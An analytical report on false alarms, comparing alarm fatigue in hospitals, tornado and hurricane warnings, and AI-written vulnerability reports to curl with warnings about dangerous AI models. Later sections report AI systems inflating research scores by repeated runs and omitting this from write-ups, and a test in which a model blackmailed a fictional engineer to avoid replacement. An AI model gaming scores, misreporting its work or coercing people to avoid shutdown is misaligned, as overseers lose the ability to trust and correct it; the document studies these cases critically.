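Weak responses to alarms have several possible causes, which lead to different predictions. People may have habituated to the alarms, so that a repeated signal no longer catches their attention. They may be overloaded, with too many alarms and too much other work to deal with each one. Or they may have inferred, correctly or not, that the alarm is usually wrong. This inference is a form of discounting, which is the right response to an alarm with a poor record.

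| Cause | What should weaken the response | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Repeated exposure, even to an accurate alarm | A rest, or a new sound |
| Overload | Too many demands at the same time | Fewer demands, even if the alarm is no more accurate |
| Inference | A record of false or unimportant alarms | Evidence that the alarm has become more accurate |

The effects of alarm frequency, workload and past reliability are hard to separate in an ordinary hospital, because the monitor that sounds most often usually also makes the most work and is the least reliable. The 2015 video study can't distinguish them for this reason. Ancker and colleagues tried to separate them by testing for habituation, which they reasoned would make acceptance of a new reminder start high and then decline. Only one of six new reminders followed that pattern. It was for flu vaccination in patients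 over 65, many of whom would already have had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season, which could also explain the decline.

Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier randomized study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50 per cent to about 35 per cent over 36 weeks. The rate may have fallen because the doctors stopped noticing the alerts or because they decided that few of their patients were suitable.

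Ancker and colleagues' evidence for overload is also mixed. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted fewer of them, but those who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which overload alone wouldn't explain. They suspect the cause is some feature of the patients, such as taking many medicines. They also mention an influential review that found no relationship, across studies, between the number of alerts and the share clinicians overrode.

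Laboratory experiments can isolate inference because the experimenter controls how often the alarm is right. Getty and colleagues varied the share of warnings that were true, and people responded more slowly when it was low. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90 per cent of participants matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability. If a quarter of the alarms were true, they would respond to about a quarter of all alarms. The rest responded to every alarm or to none.

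Probability matching shows that people can learn an alarm's reliability quite well, but it's a poor way to use that knowledge. Suppose that 25 of 100 alarms are true, and that answering an alarm means a loss of 1 unit and ignoring a true one a loss of 10. Someone who answers every alarm loses 100 units. Someone who matches probabilities by answering 25 at random loses 25 units on those responses and, on average, another 187.5 by missing three-quarters of the true alarms, for a total of 212.5. Ignoring every alarm loses 250. With these losses, it is best to answer every alarm, even though three in four are false.

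If a missed alarm counted as a loss of only 2 units, the nurse should ignore every alarm, for a total loss of 50 units, compared with 62.5 if she matched her response rate to the share of alarms that are true. Matching makes sense only if she can guess from other clues which alarms are true, as nurses often can. Readers of AI warnings could make the same mistake if they correctly judge that a certain kind of warning is right one time in four, then act on one in four when they should act on all or none, depending on the stakes.

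Paying less attention to an unreliable alarm can also free people to do more useful work. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots do a task resembling flight control while an alert system warned them of other aircraft. When a larger share of the alerts were false, the pilots complied with them less and did better at the flying task.

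### False alerts that did no measurable harm

Air traffic controllers also work with alarms that are often false. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records around 497 alerts that two aircraft were on course to come too close. Overall, 47 per cent were false, and the proportion varied between control centres. The centres with the most false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true alerts, or more cases of aircraft getting too close, as would be expected if false alerts led controllers to ignore the system.

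Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded because they were already watching the same aircraft on radar, so the alert was a back-up to their own judgement. A nurse in another room depends on the alarm much more, since she may know nothing about the patient's heart rhythm except what the monitor detects. False alarms probably do the most harm to people in her position. Most readers of AI warnings are in the same position because they can't test the models themselves.

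A false-alert rate of 47 per cent is also moderate. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts classed 313 of 315 conflict alerts as false in a West African system over 11 months. A controller who responded to alerts in proportion to their reliability would act on about two of the 315. The lack of an effect at the centres Wickens and colleagues studied does not guarantee that controllers could cope with a system this unreliable.

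### Attempts to make alarms quieter

If people ignore alarms because most are false, removing the false ones should help. After one hospital discontinued irrelevant drug alerts, its pharmacists overrode 86 per cent of alerts instead of 93 per cent, according to a study that Ancker and colleagues cite. The pharmacists may not have become more attentive, though, because removing alerts that they always overrode would also lower the rate. If they overrode 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 of those 93, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86 per cent, without paying more attention to any of them. A better test would compare how people respond to the same kind of true alarm before and after the change.

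Training may also help. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* describes a study in which intensive care nurses received a manual on handling alarms. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting the patient's signs, and dealing with the cause or telling a doctor. Nurses responded effectively to 38.9 per cent of alarms before receiving the manual and 46.9 per cent afterwards, so they still responded ineffectively to more than half. Because the study compared nurses before and after the manual, other changes in the units could have contributed to the improvement.

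Newer technology hasn't solved the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a March 2026 review, covered 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four, and some staff had switched the alerts off. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, published in July 2026, reviewed proposed remedies such as ranking alerts by importance, making doctors justify dismissing serious ones, and using machine learning to suppress alerts a doctor is likely to ignore. Researchers had found each workable only in single-site studies. Suppressing alerts a doctor tends to ignore could also hide some that she shouldn't be ignoring.

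Some people discount alerts so completely that they don't feel fatigued by them. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study from February 2026, said staff at their workplace felt no fatigue because they didn't get effective alerts and so didn't rely on them. A survey that asked only how tired people were of warnings would miss this group.

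### AI-written reports of security flaws

An AI model that searches software for security flaws is a kind of automated alarm. Its reports rate each flaw and explain at length why it matters, so they can overstate a danger in ways that a hospital monitor's beep can't. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations, have kept unusually good records of how such reports turn out.

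Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, estimated that about one in six security reports sent to the project used to describe a real flaw. By early 2026, his estimate had fallen to one in 20 or 30, according to the free software news site LWN, because people were sending in flaws that AI models had invented. Stenberg thought they did it for the money, since curl paid up to $10,000 for a critical flaw. The reward gave them a reason to make a flaw sound serious, and they lost almost nothing if it wasn't real.

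The curl project stopped paying for reports on 1 February. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) says that invented flaws had almost disappeared when curl returned to its old reporting platform in March. The team was again confirming 15 or 16 per cent of reports, even though they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Ending the payments removed one reason to send junk, but maintainers of Firefox, the Linux kernel and more than 20 other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend. Better AI models therefore probably account for much of the improvement.

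These models still overstate how much a flaw matters. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* describes a scan by Anthropic's Mythos model that curl received in May 2026. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours' work, curl's security team agreed with one, which it rated as low severity. Three of the others were behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. But nearly all of the roughly 20 other problems that the report listed as ordinary bugs were real.

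A larger batch arrived in November from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that checks important free software. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg compares the scanner's 45 claimed vulnerabilities with the maintainers' verdicts.

| Maintainers' verdict | Number of the 45 |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not even a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

In the last case, following the advice would have created the weakness that the report warned about. But 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem. The scanner's main error was calling ordinary bugs vulnerabilities. Stenberg found the reports high in quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Ordinary bugs made up 80 per cent of the batch, compared with about 43 per cent of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year.

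The gap between 45 and five looks worse than it is. The scanner rated 44 of its findings as low severity and one as medium. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for a low-severity vulnerability, and some of the 36 bugs might have met the old one. They also have a reason to confirm fewer vulnerabilities, because each one means a formal advisory and more unpaid work for many of them. Stenberg writes that he wants to reject more reports of flaws that hurt no real users.

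The errors seem to lean towards overstatement. Stenberg says it is "basically unheard of" for someone reporting a flaw to have understated it. That covers human reporters as well as AI models, and he adds that people are also bad at telling bugs from vulnerabilities. The scanner's November report classed another 23 findings as ordinary bugs, which the maintainers hadn't yet analysed. The scanner is biased towards alarm if none of these turn out to be vulnerabilities, but makes mistakes in both directions if several do.

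But dismissing the scanner would have been a serious mistake. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic had used it to find a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a curl user's computer. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and moved the next release up by two weeks. They rated the flaw high severity, as they had only two others since 2021.

### Overload without distrust

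The curl project also helps to separate overload from inference. From spring 2026 the reports it received became more accurate, so the maintainers had less reason to distrust them, but there were more of them, and each ran to hundreds of lines. If distrust were the main problem, the maintainers' situation should have improved. Stenberg says it got worse and describes the whole team as strained and overloaded.

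In July they stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. This was the weakest possible response to warnings, and disbelief played no part in it. From late October they asked people to submit less serious flaws in public, where volunteers could help assess them, and kept the private channel for the most serious ones. Stenberg often gets advice to ignore AI-written reports, but he rejects it because too many of them are right.

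A regulator or safety team could end up in the same position if AI systems produced accurate warnings faster than people could read them. An outsider who saw only that warnings went unanswered might conclude that readers had stopped believing them, and might respond with stronger wording. Stronger wording would not help readers who already believe the warnings but lack the time to deal with them.

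### Models that oversell their own research

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model "believed" the rating it gave in a vulnerability report, so an inflated rating could be an honest error. The research organisation Epoch AI got closer to an answer by reading transcripts of models at work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each had to invent a better method for a late stage of training AI models. The benchmark was a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

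Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human researchers' gain, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both reported larger gains. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If a method's score typically varies by 1 point from run to run, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above its true level.

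The transcripts show that both models recognised this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned these runs only in passing and only for some measurements, while Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little and drew heavily on existing work. Owen and Bye judge that these descriptions weren't directly untrue.

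The training data of two newer models probably included the human method. One of these models, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, but its write-up didn't mention where the idea came from.

This is the clearest measured case of AI systems overstating something, because there is a record of both what the models had worked out and what they reported. What they had worked out resembles the private estimates in the coin-jar experiment, and the omissions are a form of selective emphasis. Owen and Bye think the behaviour was probably reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route the designers didn't intend, but they can't tell how far it reflected deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

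The models were overstating their success, though, rather than a danger. Overstating success also means overstating danger when the model's task is to find dangers, such as security flaws. A model with the same habit might understate the risks if its task were to show that a product was safe.

### Does a model exaggerate because it expects doubt?

Neither Stenberg's records nor Epoch AI's transcripts contain evidence that a model inflated a claim to offset the scepticism it expected from readers. Rewards explain both cases more simply. Developers train models on tasks that reward higher scores, and a model that has learned to produce impressive results may do so whether or not readers are sceptical. Some of the curl reports have an even simpler explanation, which is that people sent them in for money.

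Readers' doubts could still lead to exaggeration through training. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever a human reviewer accepts one of its reports, and the reviewers have become so sceptical that they accept only reports that sound alarming. Training would then favour alarming wording, so the reviewers' doubts would make the model exaggerate more even if it never predicted how readers would react. This is speculation, and it would be hard to confirm from outside because developers rarely publish details of how they reward their models.

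The direct version would be easier to test. An experimenter could give a model a set of software flaws whose severity experts had agreed on, and ask it for a private rating of each flaw, followed by a report. In some trials the experimenter would tell the model that the reader trusts such reports, and in others that the reader usually assumes they are twice as alarming as they should be. The reward would be the same in every trial. If the gap between the private rating and the report widened only for the sceptical reader, the model would be compensating for doubt. If the gap was equally wide for both readers, the cause would be something else, most likely what the model's training had rewarded.

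## False alarms and strong wording in weather warnings

Weather forecasters choose both when to issue a warning and how to word it. If they think the public has stopped listening, they can warn less often or use more frightening language. Researchers have tested whether past false alarms weaken people's response to warnings and whether frightening language strengthens it, mostly by studying tornadoes and hurricanes in the United States.

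About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. The National Weather Service, which issues them, counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect.

### Deaths where false alarms are common

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for a false-alarm effect in casualty figures. The two economists used regression on data from US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to estimate how the number of people a tornado killed or injured varied with the false-alarm ratio in the area it struck. They held other influences constant, including the tornado's intensity, how often the area had tornadoes and how much notice people got.

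Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, which is roughly a typical difference between areas, expected deaths from a tornado were 12 to 29 per cent higher and injuries were 14 to 32 per cent higher. Simmons and Sutter got consistent results when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods.

The effect is large, but the data don't include what the victims did when they heard the warning. Areas with many false alarms may also be dangerous for other reasons. The Southeast has had most of the country's tornado deaths, partly because so many people there live in mobile homes. It also has frequent, weak and short-lived tornadoes, which are hard to forecast. The same places could therefore have many deaths and many false alarms even if nobody ignored a warning. A regression can adjust for such differences only as far as the data capture them.

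### What residents do and what they believe

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010 and asked 804 people what they had done. They finished each round of interviews within a month. Residents of counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. The published coefficients imply that a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with 18 per cent lower odds of taking any action and 39 per cent lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

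Yet the residents had little idea what the ratio was. When they were asked how frequent false alarms were in their area, from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65 per cent answered 1 or 2, although the true ratio was above half in most areas. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found that the true ratio didn't predict people's answers, nor did those answers predict whether people had acted.

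This fits poorly with the usual explanation of the false-alarm effect. If people respond less because they have concluded that warnings are usually wrong, those who report more false alarms should be less likely to respond. People may learn from false alarms without being able to say what they have learned. The counties may also have differed in ways unrelated to false alarms.

The second possibility is serious. Everyone interviewed after the same event had the same county false-alarm ratio, so the study effectively compares 17 places. The events ranged from violent tornadoes to two false alarms, and the regression didn't adjust for storm severity. People who saw no tornado had less reason to shelter, and because the ratio included the year of the event, the false alarm also raised their county's ratio. Only 11 per cent of the households sampled took part, and Trainor and colleagues ask readers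 to treat the result with considerable caution.

They also asked people to define a false alarm. About 41 per cent described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen as forecast. Another 35 per cent described a warning without just cause, and some said forecasters had lied. A further 7 per cent thought of siren tests and malfunctions. Because the phrase implies fault to many people, a third of readers might think an AI evaluator who admits to a false alarm is admitting to carelessness or dishonesty.

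### Is the effect a myth?

A larger survey found no sign that a high false-alarm ratio weakens people's response. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people online in 12 southeastern states in 2016 and matched each person to their county's records. On average, people estimated the false-alarm ratio at 39 per cent, but the true figure was about 87 per cent. Their estimates didn't correlate with the true ratios, and the true ratios didn't predict whether people said they had taken action after a tornado alert.

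This study was fairly large, so its null result is unlikely to be due simply to a small sample. The published coefficients and their margins of error imply that a false alarm ratio ten points higher would change the odds of acting by between a 6 per cent fall and a 15 per cent rise. That range excludes the 18 per cent fall in Trainor's survey.

The county ratios were rough, however. An average county in the survey had about 12 warnings in five years, so chance alone would move its ratio by around nine points, and the ratios varied by only about 14 points in total. Random error like this hides real effects, so the true effect could be somewhat larger than the survey's estimate. The small number of warnings also helps explain why residents don't know the ratio, since someone who hears two or three a year can't tell whether 80 or 90 per cent of them are false.

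Survey respondents who thought false alarms were more frequent were more likely to have acted, a result Lim and colleagues call puzzling. Each extra percentage point in their estimate was associated with just under 1 per cent higher odds of having acted. One possible reason is that people who pay attention to the weather notice more false alarms and also take more precautions. The survey asked how frequent false alarms were, not what share of warnings were false, so a high answer may partly reflect hearing a lot of warnings. Consistent with this, people's answers had almost no relationship to how accurate they thought the alerts were.

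Jauernic and van den Broeke's study of 640 students in Nebraska found the reverse, with each extra point lowering the odds of sheltering by nearly 1 per cent. The three surveys of perceived false alarms therefore found more action, less action and no difference, which suggests that the question doesn't measure one stable belief.

Other studies support the researchers who call the effect a myth. Trainor and colleagues list earlier work on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes that found no harm from false alarms. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, describe an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn in which participants used forecasts to decide whether to treat a town's roads against ice. False alarms had little effect, and the experimenters found no evidence that reducing them would significantly improve compliance. Ripberger and colleagues, however, found that people who thought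 tornado warnings were inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less and said they would respond less to future warnings. That effect appeared in long-term data on false alarms but not in short-term data.

When Lim and colleagues asked people why they hadn't acted in a past tornado, 1,341 said they hadn't believed the storm was a threat and 868 said earlier experience had suggested they were safe. Only 459 said they hadn't believed the alert was accurate. Apparently, people can believe a warning is accurate and still decide it doesn't apply to them. They also didn't seem to resent false alarms, since they felt more relief and gratitude, and no more anger, when a tornado didn't appear. About 58 per cent said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time, although 44 per cent said it would make them more critical. People were predicting their own reactions, and these predictions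 may be too flattering.

The evidence best fits the view that false alarms make people modestly less responsive to tornado warnings, or make little difference. The strongest evidence for a large effect comes from death tolls, but they are the measure furthest removed from people's decisions to take shelter. Even when three in four warnings are false alarms, nobody has found that the public stops responding.

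### Fewer warnings and harsher ones

The Weather Service still concluded that frequent sirens had left many residents of Joplin, Missouri, complacent before a tornado devastated the city in May 2011. In the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Harold Brooks, a scientist at the National Severe Storms Laboratory, said forecasters were no more skilful than before but had since adopted "a higher threshold for warning".

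| | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that were false alarms | 73% | 70% |
| Tornadoes that forecasters warned of | 75% | 58% |
| Average notice | 15 minutes | 8 minutes |

If each correct warning covers one tornado, forecasters issued about 203 false alarms for every 100 tornadoes in 2011 and about 135 in 2015. That meant 68 fewer false alarms but 17 more missed tornadoes, many of which were probably weak and threatened few people. But Simmons and Sutter had found that false alarms and short notice were about equally harmful, and concluded that the agency couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more of one kind of error to get less of the other. If false alarms do less harm than they estimated, the change did more harm than good. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters who are unsure to issue the warning.

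The agency believed the public was discounting its warnings and became slower to warn, which is almost the opposite of strategic exaggeration. But after the same deadly season, it also wrote more frightening tornado messages, with more specific instructions, for 2012. *Does Scary Matter?* (Perreault, Houston and Wilkins, 2014) compared the new messages with ordinary ones, in television and radio versions. The frightening messages did not change what people said they would do, and people found the ordinary ones more credible.

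A forecaster who writes that a storm could kill people who stay isn't exaggerating if she believes it. These experiments therefore test how vividly to describe a danger, not what happens when a sender overstates its probability. They still matter for the hypothesis about AI because vivid language is an obvious choice for a sender who expects to be doubted, and it may make readers suspect exaggeration even where there is none.

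### What "you may die" adds

The best-known hurricane experiment found both a benefit and a drawback. *Understanding Public Hurricane Evacuation Decisions and Responses to Forecast and Warning Messages* (Morss, Demuth and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of 255 people in the evacuation zones of Miami-Dade County, Florida. Everyone read about a fictional Category 4 hurricane that might reach Miami within 48 hours, and the researchers randomly included or omitted each of four short messages.

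One message described the impact of the storm surge, the rise in sea level that a hurricane causes along the coast. It called the surge "extremely violent, destructive, and deadly" and warned that people in at-risk areas might die if they stayed and that food, water and electricity might be unavailable for weeks. People who read it rated their likelihood of evacuating at 7.6 out of 10, versus 6.4 among those who didn't. They also rated the information as more overblown and its source as less reliable.

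A second message gave only the height of the surge, four feet or more, and how far inland it might reach. It raised the likelihood of evacuating from 6.6 to 7.3, more than half the increase produced by the message about death and destruction, and Morss and colleagues mention no loss of credibility. A third message described evacuation as the most effective protection. It barely changed people's intentions, but those who read it found the information less overblown. The fourth gave a 55 per cent chance that the eye of the storm would strike the county, and it weakened the effect of the other messages. Readers may have applied the 55 per cent to everything else they had been told.

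Readers' politics mattered more than any of the messages. The researchers measured individualism with statements such as "The government interferes too much in our everyday lives". In their fitted line, the likelihood of evacuating fell from 8.4 for the least individualist readers to 5.3 for the most. Strong individualists also found the information more overblown. So when some readers think a warning is exaggerated, the reason may be their general view of authority, which milder wording wouldn't change.

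The Miami message combined a description of what the water would do with a personal threat of death. *Is storm surge scary?* (Morss, Cuite and colleagues, 2018) separated the two in a later and larger experiment, which surveyed 1,716 people on the coasts of Connecticut, New York and New Jersey, where Hurricane Sandy had struck in 2012. Some read a high-impact message about damage to homes and neighbourhoods, and others a milder version. Separately, some read a fear message about injury and death among people who stayed, and others a neutral one.

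| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Milder version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to evacuate, impact message | 4.84 | 5.16 |
| Intention to evacuate, fear message | 4.87 | 5.15 |
| "Overblown", fear message | 3.17 | 3.35 |

Both stronger messages helped a little, but each explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in people's intentions. Only the fear message made the information seem more overblown, and only slightly. Neither message made people think the source was less reliable or expect to trust it less in future. The threat of death may therefore have caused the loss of credibility in Miami, while the description of damage did little harm. The high-impact message even made people more worried and afraid than the fear message did.

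Other influences were stronger than the choice of adjective. The best predictor of an intention to evacuate was having evacuated before Sandy. The order of the questions also mattered. The questionnaire included three other storm scenarios, and people who read this one first gave an average answer of 4.43, while those who had already read another averaged between 5.10 and 5.35.

The stronger messages also raised intentions to evacuate about as much among residents at low risk as among those at high risk. If people who are safe at home evacuate, they can clog the roads for those who need to leave.

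The effects were small partly because everyone in the second experiment had already read a forecast of winds up to 130 miles an hour and advice on evacuating. That may have been enough for most people who were inclined to leave. Stronger wording could matter more when the basic message is vague.

In Miami, readers could call a message overblown and still be more inclined to obey it, much as the clients in the dot experiment followed advice they said they distrusted. This does not show that an evaluator can lose credibility without harm, because all these experiments covered a single occasion and recorded intentions. None followed people to the next storm, when a less credible source might have found it harder to persuade them.

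### From tornadoes to AI models

AI warnings differ from tornado warnings in almost everything that makes a false-alarm record possible to keep.

| | Tornado warnings | Warnings that an AI model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Two or three a year in an average southeastern county | Occasional, and each concerns a different model |
| What the audience can see | The sky, and later the damage | Usually only the sender's report |
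| When the answer comes | When the warning expires | After years, or never |
| Effect of precautions | They protect people but don't stop the tornado | They may prevent the harm altogether |
| Sender's interests | A public agency with nothing to sell | Often a company that sells the model |

People's beliefs about how often AI warnings are wrong probably don't match the record either. Residents couldn't estimate how often tornado warnings were wrong, even though they could find out within hours whether each one was right. Readers of AI warnings have much less evidence. In Trainor's survey, people who trusted their local weather forecasters thought false alarms were less common, whatever the true ratio. Readers may likewise judge an AI company's past warnings by how much they trust the company. If so, an honest sender can't count on a good record to win over her critics, because they won't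 know what it is.

The size of any false-alarm effect carries over much less well to AI warnings. People in the Southeast have seen what tornadoes do, and sheltering takes most of them a few minutes, which could protect tornado warnings from the effect. A regulator who delays a model at an evaluator's request imposes a large cost on somebody, and will face complaints if nothing happens.

A simple model of flood warnings suggests why trust might matter more where floods are rare. Sawada and colleagues assume that a community's preparedness depends equally on its memory of past floods and its trust in the warning system. In their simulations, memory fades by 2.8 per cent a year without a flood, so it halves in about 24 years. Trust rises by 0.1 after a correct warning and falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed flood. Frequent floods keep people prepared through memory and give the system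 many chances to earn trust. If good levees make floods rare, memory fades and preparedness depends much more on trust. In one run, a series of false alarms eliminated that trust, and a flood about 12 years later did more damage than it otherwise would have, even though the warning was correct.

An AI catastrophe would be like a flood so rare that nobody remembers one. Any preparation would depend on people trusting those who warned of it.

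The rule for trust in this model is only an assumption, though, and Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that data don't fully support it. It fits tornadoes badly, because with three false alarms for each correct warning, trust would fall by 0.3 for every 0.1 it gained and soon reach its minimum. Yet the people Lim and colleagues surveyed thought that about 65 per cent of alerts were accurate. The public seems to count false alarms much less strictly than people in the model do. The broader point, that trust matters more when people have no experience of the danger, doesn't depend on the exact rule.

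If that point is right, the loss of credibility from harsh wording would do more harm with AI than with hurricanes, and the benefit would probably be smaller. People on the coast who are frightened by a hurricane warning know what to do, because it includes instructions to leave. Most readers of an AI system card can do nothing about the model it describes, so if the card frightens them, the only obvious response is to disbelieve it. Officials and executives can act, but they may be more interested in the test results than in the wording. This is an informed guess, because no experiment has tested it on AI warnings.

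A warning that people heed can look like a false alarm, so a good evaluator can end up with a bad record. Suppose the fictional evaluator flags ten models, four of which would lead to an attack if nobody took precautions. Her actual false-alarm ratio is 60 per cent. Developers respond to her flags with safeguards that stop three of the four attacks. The public sees ten warnings and one attack, and concludes that 90 per cent of her warnings were false. If the safeguards had stopped all four attacks, her apparent ratio would have been 100 per cent.

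The Weather Service doesn't have this problem, because a tornado leaves a track whether or not people took shelter. To score the evaluator fairly, someone would have to establish whether each flagged model could have given an attacker the help she described, which doesn't depend on whether an attack ever takes place.

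## Overstatement and understatement in dangerous-capability reports

Nobody scores AI warnings the way the Weather Service scores tornado warnings, but a few well-known cases are documented well enough to compare what the sender wrote, what the press reported and what people learned later. When these differ, the sender may have exaggerated, taken a precaution or made an honest mistake, or someone else may have changed the message in retelling it.

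### The model that was "too dangerous to release"

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue any passage a user gave it. OpenAI released a small version but withheld the full one because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. The company called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. The Guardian's headline was "New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators". Many people remember only "too dangerous to release", without the "may", which is a stronger claim than anything OpenAI had written.

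OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Two researchers at Brown University had already published their own copy of the full model in August.

The lack of misuse is weak evidence against the warning, because only OpenAI and its partners had the full model for about six of those nine months. OpenAI also gave no probability, so its warning can't be scored. People did later use AI to produce spam and fake news sites in bulk, but with much more capable models.

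Withholding GPT-2 was a precaution. Delaying a research model by a few months did little harm, so the cost-loss rule would justify the delay even if serious misuse was unlikely. The press then treated the precaution more like a finding that the model was dangerous. GPT-2 may well be the model people had in mind when they asked Katja Grace whether AI safety researchers had cried wolf.

### Eight ransomware gangs

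The next overstatement began in the researchers' own summary, and the press had less to do with it. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) reported on 2,811 attacks with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. They and others stated the paper's finding more strongly as they repeated it.

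| Where it appeared | What AI had to do with about 80% of attacks |
|---|---|
| Results section of the paper | The attacks were "attributed to threat actors utilizing AI" |
| Executive summary of the paper | "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" |
| Headline of an MIT Sloan blog post | The attacks "now use artificial intelligence" |
| Trade press | The attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" |

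The blog headline comes from *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, which summarizes The Register's coverage. Sivesind (2025) wrote the last version in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, assuring readers that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

Even the cautious version in the results section is weaker than it sounds. Siegel and colleagues listed eight criminal groups that they classed as AI users and gave the number of attacks by each. These add up to exactly 2,272, or 80.83 per cent of the 2,811 attacks, so the figure counts every attack by those groups, whether or not AI played any part in it. LockBit alone made 815 of the attacks. If Siegel and colleagues were wrong to class it as an AI user, the figure would fall to 52 per cent.

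Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of these groups, thought the paper was wrong about nearly all of them. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* quotes his complaint that it described almost every major group as using AI "without any evidence". The paper also described Emotet as driven by AI, though he said the malware hadn't existed for years. According to *MIT releases, then quietly removes, nonsense AI cybersecurity paper*, he added that the paper cited reports from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that never mentioned AI. CISA advisories are the only references for four of the eight groups listed, and those four made 75 per cent of the attacks counted in the paper.

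MIT Sloan withdrew the paper in autumn 2025. Techzine reported that the school also gave its blog post a more neutral title. Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. This defence was odd because the paper's subtitle already gave a measurement.

The true share is still unknown. *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont as saying that incident responders mostly find that attackers got in by old methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. That is good evidence against attacks that AI runs from start to finish, but weaker evidence against criminals' use of AI to write a convincing email or fix code, which might leave no trace.

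This is the clearest overstatement of evidence among the cases here. The authors knew how they had counted, and "AI drives" is a much stronger claim than the count supports. It was exaggeration only if they noticed the difference, and nobody has published a draft or private estimate that would settle this. Safe Security sells an AI product for defending against such attacks, so it stood to gain from a high figure even if every reader took it at face value.

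### Blackmail at an invented company

In May 2025 Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model would sometimes resort to blackmail. Testers had it act as an assistant at an invented company and gave it emails revealing that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version of the scenario, the model threatened to expose the affair in 84 per cent of trials. Anthropic explained that the testers had left the model no options except blackmail and accepting its replacement, and that the model preferred milder methods, such as pleading by email, when these were available. In June Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. Most sometimes chose blackmail, but Anthropic wrote that it knew of no such case in real use.

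A TechCrunch headline in May was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". Someone who read only the headline would think the engineers were real, but they were fictional characters in a test scenario.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on AI "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals that people didn't intend, and criticises the research as well as the headlines about it. The paper comes from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It compares the work on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Those researchers lived with their animals, collected impressive anecdotes and rarely checked how often such signs would occur by chance. Excitement collapsed after one of them, Herb Terrace, reviewed recordings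 of his chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research has similar faults: it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models in language that suggests human motives. They point out that Anthropic's supplementary material on the blackmail study acknowledged that the scenario closed off other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Such a study, they think, shows that a model can behave unethically but gives little evidence of how often it would do so elsewhere. They compare the model to an actor, who is no more likely to shoot people after playing a gangster convincingly.

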